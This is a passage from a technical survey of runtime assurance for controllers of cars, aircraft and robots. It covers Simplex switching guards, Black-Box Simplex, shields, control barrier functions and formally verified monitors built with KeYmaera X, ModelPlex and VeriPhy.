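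Offline reachability analysis can produce sets of other shapes. The tool starts from states in which engineers expect the fallback to work and computes enclosures of all the states the plant could reach under the fallback's control. If every new enclosure eventually lies inside the earlier ones, and none contains an unsafe state, their union has both properties of R. The enclosures are larger than the true reachable set, so the analysis often fails for states that are recoverable.

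In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues start with such a set and enlarge it while the plant runs. When the controller proposes an action that leads outside the set, the tool tries to prove that the fallback could recover from there. If it succeeds, it permanently adds the new states. They tested this on a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track and leave the kerbs within two time units of touching them. Calculating the initial set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and each extension took less than a second. After many extensions on the first lap, the number settled at around 40 per lap.

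Attempting larger extensions reduced the number needed from 2,945 to 803, but more attempts failed, and the fallback took over 268 times instead of 123. The simulated car could change speed instantly, so stopping distance was not a problem. A realistic car model would have more variables, which would probably make the analysis much slower.

The monitor can also do most of the calculation while the system is running. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that predicts what would happen if the fallback took over. The current state is recoverable if the plant would stay within its limits for the next few seconds and end up in a small set of states that engineers have already proved safe, such as those in which a vehicle is standing still. Engineers need to work out only that small set in advance. The drawback is that errors in the model or the sensor readings have more time to grow if the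 monitor has to predict further ahead.

*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Johnson, Bak and colleagues, 2016) combined offline analysis with a reachability calculation that runs while the plant operates. For an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, the set of states it could verify was more than twice as large as with the earlier approach. The calculation ran on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers, so it does not require a powerful computer, at least for a plant as simple as a pendulum.

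### Black-Box Simplex: a stored plan instead of a verified fallback

These methods still need a fallback that engineers have analysed, and for plants with nonlinear motion there is no standard way to design one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery.) Their monitor always holds a plan, a list of commands that would keep the plant safe forever from its current state. Each step of the loop works as follows:

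1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. A planner, which is also unverified, writes a plan that starts with this command and then brings the plant to safety. A car might pull over and stop.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plant stays safe throughout and ends in a condition that is safe forever, such as standing at the roadside, the new plan replaces the stored one. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
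4. The monitor sends the first command in the stored plan to the plant and removes it from the list. If only one command is left, the monitor keeps repeating it.

The invariant is that the stored plan is safe from the current state. A new plan replaces the old one only after passing the check, and once the first command of a safe plan has been carried out, the rest of the plan is safe from the next state. Engineers have to supply one safe plan for the starting state, which is much easier than designing a fallback that works from every state the controller might reach. They never need to calculate R, because a safe plan is evidence that the current state is recoverable.

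Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on seven simulated robots crossing a circle, using a planner they had deliberately made unreliable. At the eleventh step, the planner produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and all seven robots reached safety by following the previous plan.

A single simulation is enough only if the plant behaves exactly as the model predicts. To allow for disturbances, the monitor has to compute a set that contains every state the plan could lead to. For the seven robots, which have 28 variables in total, this took about two milliseconds on a laptop because their motion is linear.

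### Fifteen aircraft on a collision course

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues report a much harder test with simulated F-16 fighters. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle at the same altitude, and the unverified controller sends each one straight across the centre. The planner uses neural networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system. Sheikhi and colleagues adapted it to larger groups, although most earlier analysis had covered only two aircraft.

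With three aircraft, two of them came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone, well inside the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. With the Black-Box Simplex monitor set to require 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the flights were safe with or without the monitor, but the minimum distance was 5,342 feet under the networks alone and 1,600 feet with the monitor. The aircraft flew much closer to their intended routes with the monitor because it intervened only when necessary.

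In the largest test, 15 aircraft with a total of 240 variables stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart. They flew a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. Calculating the recoverable set on a grid would be infeasible with this many variables. Black-Box Simplex can handle them because its monitor simulates only one path through the possible states at each step, and the computation this takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of aircraft.

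The monitor might be too slow for use in flight. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor core simulates 15 aircraft in turn, that falls to less than four times real time. The monitor makes a decision every two seconds, so it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight, and turning 15 fast aircraft away from each other would probably take longer. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would help. If a decision is late, the aircraft safely follow the stored plan, but if decisions are often late, the unverified controller is rarely used. The design also assumes that one monitor has access to the state of every aircraft and can command them all.

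### Returning control

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the original Simplex design stayed in control until a person switched the other controller back on. This may suit a laboratory, but a car that has braked once on a motorway shouldn't need an engineer to switch its other controller back on.

Returning control as soon as the rule permits is safe, because the monitor continues to check every action. But it can cause chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth between controllers. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and allows any action above the threshold, and the car is 65.5 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s. This is just below the threshold, so the fallback brakes fully for a second. The car is now 48.5 metres away at 14 m/s. At that speed the threshold is only 39.6 metres, so the network regains control. If it accelerates, the next check triggers full braking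 again. The ride is safe but probably uncomfortable, and Hobbs and colleagues note that chattering can also wear out the machinery.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s driving around obstacles. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. Control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch for several steps. For plants where distance is a poor guide, they simulate the network's behaviour and return control if the monitor would not have to intervene in the near future.

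Hysteresis does not help if the two controllers have conflicting goals. In the robot tests by Sheikhi and colleagues, the unverified controller drives the robots across the circle, while the planner's backup commands push them out of it. With 13 or more robots, the group kept switching between the two controllers until time ran out, and no robot reached its destination in any of the 20 runs. This was partly because a single conflict forced every robot to follow the stored plan.

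Mixing the new plan with the stored one solved most of this problem. When the monitor rejects a new plan, it replaces one robot's commands with that robot's stored commands and checks again. If necessary, it continues until every robot is following the stored plan, which is known to be safe. The success rate rose from zero to 94% with 13 robots, but reached only 59% with 16. The repeated checks also take more computing time.

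### Learning from refusals

Neural Simplex retrains the network to trigger fewer switches to the fallback, without affecting the safety guarantee. The network keeps proposing actions while the fallback is in control, and a training program penalises it for each action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set.

In 10,000 runs with the rover, the monitor intervened in 456. The fallback was in control for about 71,000 steps, each producing one training update. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting positions, before and after this retraining. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs before retraining and in eight afterwards. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for three million more samples improved the network less than the 71,000 updates did.

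Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the artificial pancreas's initial network. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. This is a good test result, but it doesn't prove that the network is safe, so the monitor must stay in place.

The penalties were essential. Phan and colleagues tested them on an inverted pendulum against a method that replaces each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trains the network only on the replacement. Networks trained that way proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, typically within 15 steps, while networks trained with penalties never did. Apparently, a network doesn't learn that an action is a mistake if the guard corrects it during training without a penalty.

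### Several fallback controllers

Another way to reduce needless interventions is to have more than one fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a guard with two fallback controllers for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. The slow controller can recover from more states, and the faster one returns to the path sooner. The monitor allows an action if either could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the slow controller can hand over to the faster one once that is safe, but the faster one can't hand back, so control can't switch rapidly between them.

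The recoverable set also depends on how sharply the path bends. Jäger and colleagues calculated a separate set for each range of curvature, which took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor uses only the sets for bends the robot could reach during a recovery, so a sharp bend elsewhere on the route does not make the monitor more conservative. On the robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, within the 50 available.

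They tested the guard by reversing the controller's steering for three seconds. In simulations that used the same model as the proof, the robot always stayed within a metre of its path. With both fallbacks, it drifted slightly farther before the monitor intervened. The average was 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 for the slow fallback alone and 0.39 for the faster one alone.

The real robot did much worse at first, straying from its path by between 5 and 11 metres when the monitor predicted only one step ahead, as the theory requires. The model had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor response time. Predicting ten steps ahead prevented most violations, but only 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, prevented them in every set-up. The longer prediction makes the monitor intervene earlier, which compensates for errors in the model. Jäger and colleagues found the right length by experiment, so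 the proof does not cover it.

They then put the guard around a neural network that had learned to drive from human demonstrations, and this time the guard predicted 12 steps ahead. In three runs on an urban route, the fallbacks intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. These results suggest that a reasonably good controller can run without intervention most of the time, though three runs are too few to show that predicting 12 steps ahead is enough.

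When a guard of this kind intervenes, it may do far more than necessary. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s, the monitor checks once a second, and the network's next command would hold that speed. The monitor must reject the command, and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². Braking at just 0.9 m/s² until the next check would also have kept the car in the recoverable set.

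## Correcting single actions: shields and barrier functions

A guard can make that smaller correction itself, leaving the unverified controller in charge and changing only the actions that would take the plant out of the recoverable set. If the model has finitely many states, the guard is usually a table of permitted actions, called a shield. For continuous motion, it is usually a short calculation with a barrier function.

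### Building a shield

Suppose a robot works in a corridor of five squares. Squares 2, 3 and 4 have heated floors, and the robot must never spend three steps in a row on them. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right. The floor slopes down to the right, so a move to the right may carry the robot one or two squares. A wall at each end stops it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) first turns the safety property into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how close the system is to breaking the rule. The corridor's automaton counts consecutive steps on heated squares and has the states 0, 1, 2 and "broken". Pairing the count with the robot's square gives eight states where the rule is unbroken: squares 1 and 5 with a count of 0, and each heated square with a count of 1 or 2.

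These states become positions in a game. The robot picks an action, and its opponent, the environment, determines how far the robot slides. The solver removes every position where, whatever action the robot picks, the environment can cause it to break the rule or reach a position already removed. It repeats this until nothing changes. In the corridor it removes only square 3 with a count of 2. From there, staying or moving left would mean a third step on a heated square, and so would moving right if the robot travels only one square. The other seven positions form the winning region, from which the robot can obey the rule forever, however far it slides.

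The shield permits an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region:

| Square | Count of 0 | Count of 1 | Count of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any action | – | – |
| 2 | – | left, stay | left |
| 3 | – | left, right | none (removed) |
| 4 | – | stay, right | right |
| 5 | any action | – | – |

When the robot is on square 2 with a count of 1, moving right would not break the rule yet, and the robot would escape if it slid to square 4. The shield blocks the move because the robot might stop on square 3. The robot can therefore cross from left to right only if it happens to slide from square 1 to square 3.

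A preemptive shield gives the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the controller's chosen action and replaces it if necessary, so it also works with a finished controller that was built without a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds enforce the rule and interfere as little as possible, since they block an action only if the environment could then force a violation. No one has to design a fallback, because every position in the winning region has at least one permitted action.

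Their water tank example shows how the game accounts for future steps. The tank holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could fill the tank before the valve may close.

A much simpler program can check the finished table, so nobody has to trust the solver. The program checks that the starting state is in the table, that no listed state breaks the rule, that each listed state has a permitted action, and that every result of every permitted action is also in the table. The proof still depends on the model, and would no longer apply if the floor could carry the robot three squares.

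### Learning under a shield

Shields are especially useful in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error to maximize reward, because without a shield the controller has to crash in order to learn to avoid crashing.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small simulated problems. In two grids, of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 squares, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls. It also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps in the smaller grid, and colliding with another moving robot in the larger one. Building the shields took 2 and 0.6 seconds respectively. The shielded robots never broke a rule and tended to learn faster than unshielded ones. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one.

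They also shielded a controller for the video game *Seaquest*, in which the player must bring a submarine to the surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation without changing the score. The controller received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A shield for a camera-guided car could not read the state of its surroundings directly in this way.

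### Games too large to solve

Shield synthesis is prone to state explosion because it has to consider every state of the model. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to build a single shield for three cars driving in a line. Each of the two controlled cars chose an acceleration once a second and had to stay less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without hitting it. After 12 hours the computation was less than 3% complete. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, it finished in 78 minutes.

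Building a separate shield for each car cut the computation time from 78 minutes to 3 seconds. No car can stop the one behind from running into it, so each shield has to assume that the car behind will keep its distance, which that car's own shield guarantees. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, so the argument isn't circular. For the full 200 metres, one shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the researchers reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

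The shielded cars kept larger gaps than cars driven by the best unshielded controller. The summed distance between cars, which training tried to minimize, was 26,435 with shields and 16,854 with that unshielded controller, which followed so closely that it risked crashing.

For continuous motion, a tool can divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as a state. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a ball that a player must keep bouncing. The tool processed 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds, then merged neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into 2,972 regions so that the table of permitted actions would fit on a small computer. It estimates where each cell can lead by simulating a few sample points, so it may miss a possible outcome. A controller trained under the shield did not fail in any of 10,000 simulated runs. This puts the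 chance of failure below 0.053% per run with 99% confidence, but does not prove that the controller is safe.

A better choice of variables can make the game much smaller. Describing the ball by its energy and speed instead of height and speed cut the game to 1,300 cells and the computation to 5 seconds. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) argues that many practical systems will need such changes of variables, but finding a good one requires knowledge of the particular plant.

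### Barrier functions

A barrier function, here called h, needs no table. Like the neural certificates that Henzinger and colleagues checked, it is negative in every unsafe state. The guard, often called a safety filter, permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large, it may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero h may not fall at all. A plant that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore stays there.

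For the car, h can be the distance that would be left over after full braking, d − v²/(2B). If the car accelerates at a, then h changes at the rate −v − va/B. With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes

a ≤ B(γh/v − 1)

The filter then chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the one the network proposed, a_des:

minimise (a − a_des)²
subject to a ≤ B(γh/v − 1) and −B ≤ a ≤ A

This is a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a squared quantity within linear limits. With v = 20 m/s, A = 3 m/s², B = 6 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, a network that proposes a steady speed gets these results:

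| Distance to lorry | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² | 0 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

The proof has to show that h is negative in every unsafe state and that every state with h ≥ 0 has a permitted action. For the car, h is negative whenever d is, and full braking always satisfies the condition because γh/v can't be negative when h ≥ 0. A theorem prover can check this in a few lines.

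For most plants, nobody knows a suitable h. Finding one is about as hard as calculating a recoverable set, because the states with h ≥ 0 are such a set. A neural network can learn h from examples, but then someone has to verify the network.

### When no action is permitted

A function that looks suitable may still require more than the actuators can deliver. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give the example of an object whose acceleration the controller can set anywhere between −2 and 2. One requirement is that position plus velocity never falls below −1, so h is position plus velocity plus 1. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, h is 0.2, so the object satisfies the requirement. But its motion lowers h by 2.8 per second, while the barrier condition with α(h) = h allows a fall of only 0.2 per second.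 The controller would need an acceleration of at least 2.6, which exceeds the limit of 2, so the quadratic program has no solution.

Mousavi and colleagues repair the design by certifying a smaller set of states, which excludes moving that fast at that position. A separate calculation, done in advance, proves that every state in the smaller set has a permitted action. They also identify conflicts that tuning α cannot remove, where engineers have to change the requirements or the set.

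The program can also have no solution when the actuators have no limits. If h were the distance to the lorry, it would change at the rate −v, which the acceleration does not affect at that instant. Two barrier conditions can require opposite actions. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that certain families of conditions never conflict, but many designs have no such proof. For instance, the safety theorem in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) assumes that the program always has a solution.

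Some filters avoid the problem by allowing the program to relax the barrier condition. The filter in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) can relax it but never exceeds the actuators' limits. Its program had a solution at all 74,590 control steps of a racing test. That keeps the controller running, but it does not prove that the vehicle avoids collisions, particularly since this filter's h is a learned approximation. Engineers who keep the condition strict need either a proof that a solution always exists or a fallback for when it doesn't.

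### The solver and the time between steps

When there are several barrier conditions, the guard usually runs a numerical solver, which approaches the answer in repeated steps and may stop early or finish late. Engineers can avoid proving the solver correct by adding a small check after it. The check substitutes the solver's answer into each condition and calls the fallback if any condition fails or the answer is late.

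Sometimes no solver is necessary. For the car, the program takes the smaller of the network's acceleration and the highest permitted acceleration. Mousavi and colleagues show that many conditions can reduce to a few such comparisons if the conditions restrict the same combinations of inputs. In a simulated aircraft, the six upper and lower limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load reduced to two comparisons. The sideways load peaked at 0.0077 g, within its limit of 0.008 g. A filter that covered only roll rate and sideslip let the load reach 0.0098 g.

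Even an exact answer may be unsafe by the end of the time step, because the barrier condition applies only to a single instant. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the table above permits an acceleration of 2 m/s². If the guard acts only once a second, the car can accelerate at this rate until the next step, travelling 21 metres and reaching 22 m/s. It is then 39 metres from the lorry but needs 40.3 metres to stop.

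Acting ten times a second prevents this particular failure, but a proof has to cover the interval between steps in every state. For the car, the guard can require that h still be at least zero at the end of the step. With one check a second, this gives the correction of 0.9 m/s² at 50 metres. Mousavi and colleagues prove their guarantees for a linear model in continuous time. Their simulated aircraft was nonlinear and received a new command every 0.01 seconds, so they describe the simulation results as empirical.

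### Correcting compared with switching

Barrier filters' corrections, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as smooth and minimally invasive, are minimal at each instant but not necessarily over a whole journey. If the network holds 20 m/s and the guard checks ten times a second, a switching guard that simulates each action does nothing until the car is about 35 metres from the lorry, then brakes fully. The filter with γ = 1 starts braking gently at 53 metres. Raising γ to 10 delays the first correction to about 35 metres, but the braking then builds up much more abruptly.

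A shield does most of its computing in advance and only looks up an action while the plant runs. A barrier filter does a small calculation at each step. A switching guard can be as fast if it uses a precomputed set, but it takes longer if it has to simulate the fallback.

The methods differ more in their proofs. Checking a shield is automatic, but the work grows with the size of its table. The proof for a barrier function can be a few lines long, but someone has to find the function and account for the time between steps. A switching guard needs either a fallback that engineers have analysed or a stored plan, as in Black-Box Simplex, which can handle far more variables than a grid-based shield.

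Engineers can also combine the methods. A shield's automaton can express rules that involve memory, such as the one about the heated floor, but the shield's game needs a finite number of states. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan) attaches the automaton to a switching guard, which works with continuous motion. The guard approves a planned series of actions only if those actions are certain to bring the plant and the automaton to a state that the backup controller can handle.

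### Whether controllers come to depend on the guard

A controller trained with a guard may never learn to be safe by itself, as happened with the pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained without penalties. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even with a penalty, the final controller may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured this dependence as part of a study of 880 trained controllers. They tested each controller with its guard on and off. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, while obeying speed limits. These are the average success rates for one learning algorithm with a switching guard that simulates its fallback:

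| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the guard. The result varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, and penalties made dependence less likely. Controllers trained with switching guards that used a precomputed safe set did well without a guard most consistently. They suggest that barrier filters, which intervene earlier, leave the controller less freedom to explore. When they judged controllers with the guard off, training without any guard but with penalties for violations worked best overall. Violations during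 such training are acceptable in a simulator but could cause damage on a real machine.

A controller that depends on a safety filter need not perform worse, as long as the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it could take the plant out of the largest possible recoverable set. A controller that learns the best behaviour under such a filter, and then runs with the same filter, gets as much reward in the long run as the best controller that is always safe. The theorem does not cover an overcautious filter, which may block the best behaviour.

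They tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot with two approximate filters. One used a neural network to predict whether a state was safe, but allowed some violations. The other simulated each action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed none. Controllers trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.

If a faulty sensor misleads the guard, a controller that has learned to drive safely by itself might still avoid a crash, but one that depends on the guard's corrections probably won't. Testing a controller in simulation with its guard switched off, as Hamilton and colleagues did, shows how much protection would remain if the guard failed.

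## From a proof to a running monitor

The braking rule for the car is an inequality between real numbers, but the car needs machine code that applies it ten times a second, on a computer that may also run the neural network. A correct theorem does not keep the car safe if an engineer copies the rule wrongly, if a number overflows, or if a bug in the network's software overwrites the monitor's memory. Researchers have built tools that prove many of the steps between the theorem and the machine.

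### The car as a program with a differential equation

The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic, which describes a hybrid system as a short program. Some of the program's statements are differential equations. The car and its guard look like this:

```
( ( ?(d ≥ D); a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)   ∪   a := −B );
  t := 0;
  { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T } )*
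```

As before, d is the distance to a point just short of the lorry, v is the speed, A and B are the strongest acceleration and braking, and T is the longest time between checks. The braking rule requires a distance of D = v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

The first line is a choice, marked ∪. If the car is at least D metres away, the acceleration a can take any value from −B to A. The car can also brake fully at any distance. A question mark introduces a test, and the logic discards every run that fails one. The second line resets a clock. The third describes the motion. The distance shrinks at rate v, the speed changes at rate a, and the clock runs at rate 1. The motion can continue for any length of time, as long as the car does not roll backwards and the clock does not pass T. The star repeats the whole program any number of times.

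The network appears only as `a := ∗`, which stands for any command it might give. The safety theorem is

d ≥ v²/(2B) ∧ v ≥ 0 → [car] d ≥ 0

where "car" is the program above and the square brackets mean "after every run of". A run may end partway through the motion, so the theorem also covers the moments between checks.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. The engineer supplies an invariant, in this case d ≥ v²/(2B) and v ≥ 0, which means that the car can still stop. The invariant holds at the start, and it implies d ≥ 0 because v²/(2B) is never negative. The remaining step is to prove that each pass through the loop preserves the invariant.

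If the car brakes fully for t seconds, its speed falls to v − Bt and its distance to d − vt + Bt²/2. Subtracting the new stopping distance, (v − Bt)²/(2B), from the new distance leaves d − v²/(2B), exactly the margin the car had before. If the car follows the network's command, it must satisfy

d − vt − at²/2 ≥ (v + at)²/(2B)

for every permitted a and t. The hardest case is a = A and t = T, and multiplying it out gives d ≥ D, which the program has already tested.

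KeYmaera X reduces the theorem to statements like this one about real numbers and passes them to an arithmetic solver. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) report in *VeriPhy* that proofs about models of this size are typically automatic once someone supplies the invariants.

### ModelPlex: turning the model into a check

The theorem applies to the real car only as long as the car behaves like the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a way to test this while the system runs, by checking whether the model could have moved from one set of readings to the next. The paper uses a water tank as its example, but the steps are the same for the car.

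With a plus sign for the newer readings, the question in differential dynamic logic is whether

⟨car⟩ (d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

is true, where the angle brackets mean "after some run of". This would be a perfect monitor, but a computer can't evaluate it ten times a second, because it would have to search through infinitely many commands and solve a differential equation for each. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies the formula in advance:

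1. It removes the loop. If every pair of consecutive readings fits a single pass, the whole drive fits the repeated program.
2. It translates the statements into logic. A test becomes a condition, and a choice becomes "or". The statement `a := ∗` becomes "there is a value a such that".
3. It replaces the differential equation with its solution. There must be a duration r for which d⁺ = d − vr − ar²/2 and v⁺ = v + ar. At every moment s from 0 to r, the speed v + as must be at least zero and s must not exceed T.
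4. It removes the quantifiers, which are the phrases "there is" and "every". The formula also says that a equals a⁺ and r equals t⁺, so the prover can substitute these known values. The speed changes at a constant rate, so it is lowest at one end of the interval, and checking v and v⁺ covers every moment between them.

What remains is ordinary arithmetic:

```
(d ≥ D and −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A)  or  a⁺ = −B
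d⁺ = d − v·t⁺ − a⁺·(t⁺)²/2   and   v⁺ = v + a⁺·t⁺
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T   and   v ≥ 0   and   v⁺ ≥ 0
```

Each simplification is a proof step, so the prover finishes with a proof that readings satisfying these lines fit the model. Doing this in advance makes the monitor fast, because removing quantifiers can take time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, while evaluating the resulting formula for particular numbers takes time proportional to its length.

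Deriving the formula mechanically also prevents mistakes that are easy to make by hand. For example, an engineer who sees the program set the clock to zero might require t⁺ = 0, forgetting that the clock runs during the motion, and the monitor would then reject every reading.

### Three monitors

Mitsch and Platzer derive three kinds of monitor from one model:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
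|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | before a command reaches the actuators | the model permits this command |
| Model monitor | when new readings arrive | the plant moved as the model predicts |
| Prediction monitor | before a command reaches the actuators | the invariant will hold until the next check, even if the motion differs from the model by up to a stated amount |

For the car, the controller monitor is essentially the first line of the formula. It is the switching rule of the Simplex architecture, with an added proof that the rule matches the model.

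The model monitor can detect ice. If the car brakes fully at 20 m/s, its speed should be 19.4 m/s a tenth of a second later. A reading of 19.8 m/s means the car is braking at a third of the expected strength, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm may come too late, because the fallback uses the same brakes and is also on ice.

The prediction monitor is meant to act before that happens. It needs a limit on how far the plant can deviate from the model. Without one, no monitor can guarantee safety, because the plant could deviate by any amount between two readings. The monitor rejects any command that could break the invariant under the worst deviation the limit allows.

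Real readings never match a formula exactly, so a model monitor that required equality would raise alarms constantly. Mitsch and Platzer put the expected errors into the model before proving it safe. In the water tank, for example, the measured level may differ from the true one by up to a fixed amount, the clock may drift, and the flow may vary. The monitor then checks whether errors within the modeled limits could explain the readings.

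In a simulation of a water tank, the controller and model monitors ran checks every two seconds. At four seconds, the controller monitor detected an unsafe command and the fallback drained the tank. From twelve seconds on, slightly more water flowed in than the controller had commanded. The model monitor detected the discrepancy at the next check, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing. The controller monitor could not have detected this because the command itself was permissible.

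### How large the monitors are

Mitsch and Platzer also derived monitors for models from earlier research, including adaptive cruise control, a robot that avoids obstacles and a car that obeys variable speed limits. They used both KeYmaera X and its predecessor, KeYmaera 3. The table gives the size of each controller monitor as the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in its formula:

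| Model | Steps in the safety proof | Size, KeYmaera 3 | Manual steps, KeYmaera 3 | Size, KeYmaera X | Manual steps, KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 20 | 8 of 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 969 | 84 | 48 of 83 | 78 | 0 |
| Robot | 3,350 | 121 | 68 of 98 | 108 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 410 | 2,452 | 247 of 377 | 163 | 0 |

A processor can evaluate 163 operators in far less than a millisecond. The improvement came from how KeYmaera X handles choices in the model. The older prover split the proof into separate branches and repeated nearly the same conditions in each, while KeYmaera X rewrites a single formula in place.

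The automation was less complete for the other two kinds of monitor. The older prover's model monitor for the speed-limit car had 19,850 operators. KeYmaera X produced only one model monitor, for the water tank, with 58 operators. It could not yet produce prediction monitors. The older prover made one, also for the water tank, and 31 of the 135 proof steps were manual. The table also leaves out the work of writing the models and proving them safe.

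### From real numbers to machine code

As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, a ModelPlex formula is still a statement about real numbers, so a computer can't run it directly. A careless translation can be dangerous. Suppose an engineer stores the car's speed in millimetres per second as a 32-bit integer. At 50 m/s, the square of the speed is 2.5 billion, but the largest number that fits is about 2.1 billion. On most processors the result wraps round to about −1.8 billion. The monitor would then calculate a braking distance of −150 metres instead of 208 and approve full acceleration towards the lorry.

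VeriPhy, a tool by Bohrer and colleagues, rules out such errors with a chain of proofs. It generates a guard, which they call a sandbox, from a model that KeYmaera X has proved safe. The guard runs the unverified controller, applies the controller monitor, and sends either the approved command or the fallback's command to the actuators. It then reads the sensors and checks the motion. KeYmaera X proves that this whole loop is safe.

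VeriPhy then replaces each real number with an interval, stored as two 32-bit integers with the true value between them. When a sum is too large to store, the program records only that the value is at least the largest number it can store. A comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if one value lies between 5 and 7 and another between 6 and 8, it is unknown which is larger. The guard accepts a command only if the formula is definitely true, so an unknown result triggers the fallback. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that whenever the interval version gives a definite answer, the real-number version gives the same one.

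In the last step, VeriPhy writes the guard in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct in the theorem prover HOL4. The compiler produces machine code for ARM or x64 processors, and the proof also applies to that code.

Joining three provers adds the risk that they define the same symbols differently. Bohrer and colleagues therefore wrote a checker for KeYmaera X's proofs and proved the checker correct in Isabelle, although it accepts the arithmetic solver's answers without checking them. The proofs for their guards were about 200,000 steps long, and the compiled checker took 6.5 seconds on the robot example below.

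### Tests on a small robot

Bohrer and colleagues tested a guard on a wheeled robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi. Its top speed was 25 centimetres per second, and each pass through the control loop took about a fifth of a second. In the model, the robot can stop instantly, but the real one needed about 2.5 centimetres to stop, so they subtracted that from every distance reading. The guard lets the robot drive only if the remaining distance is at least 5.5 centimetres, which is the top speed multiplied by 0.22 seconds.

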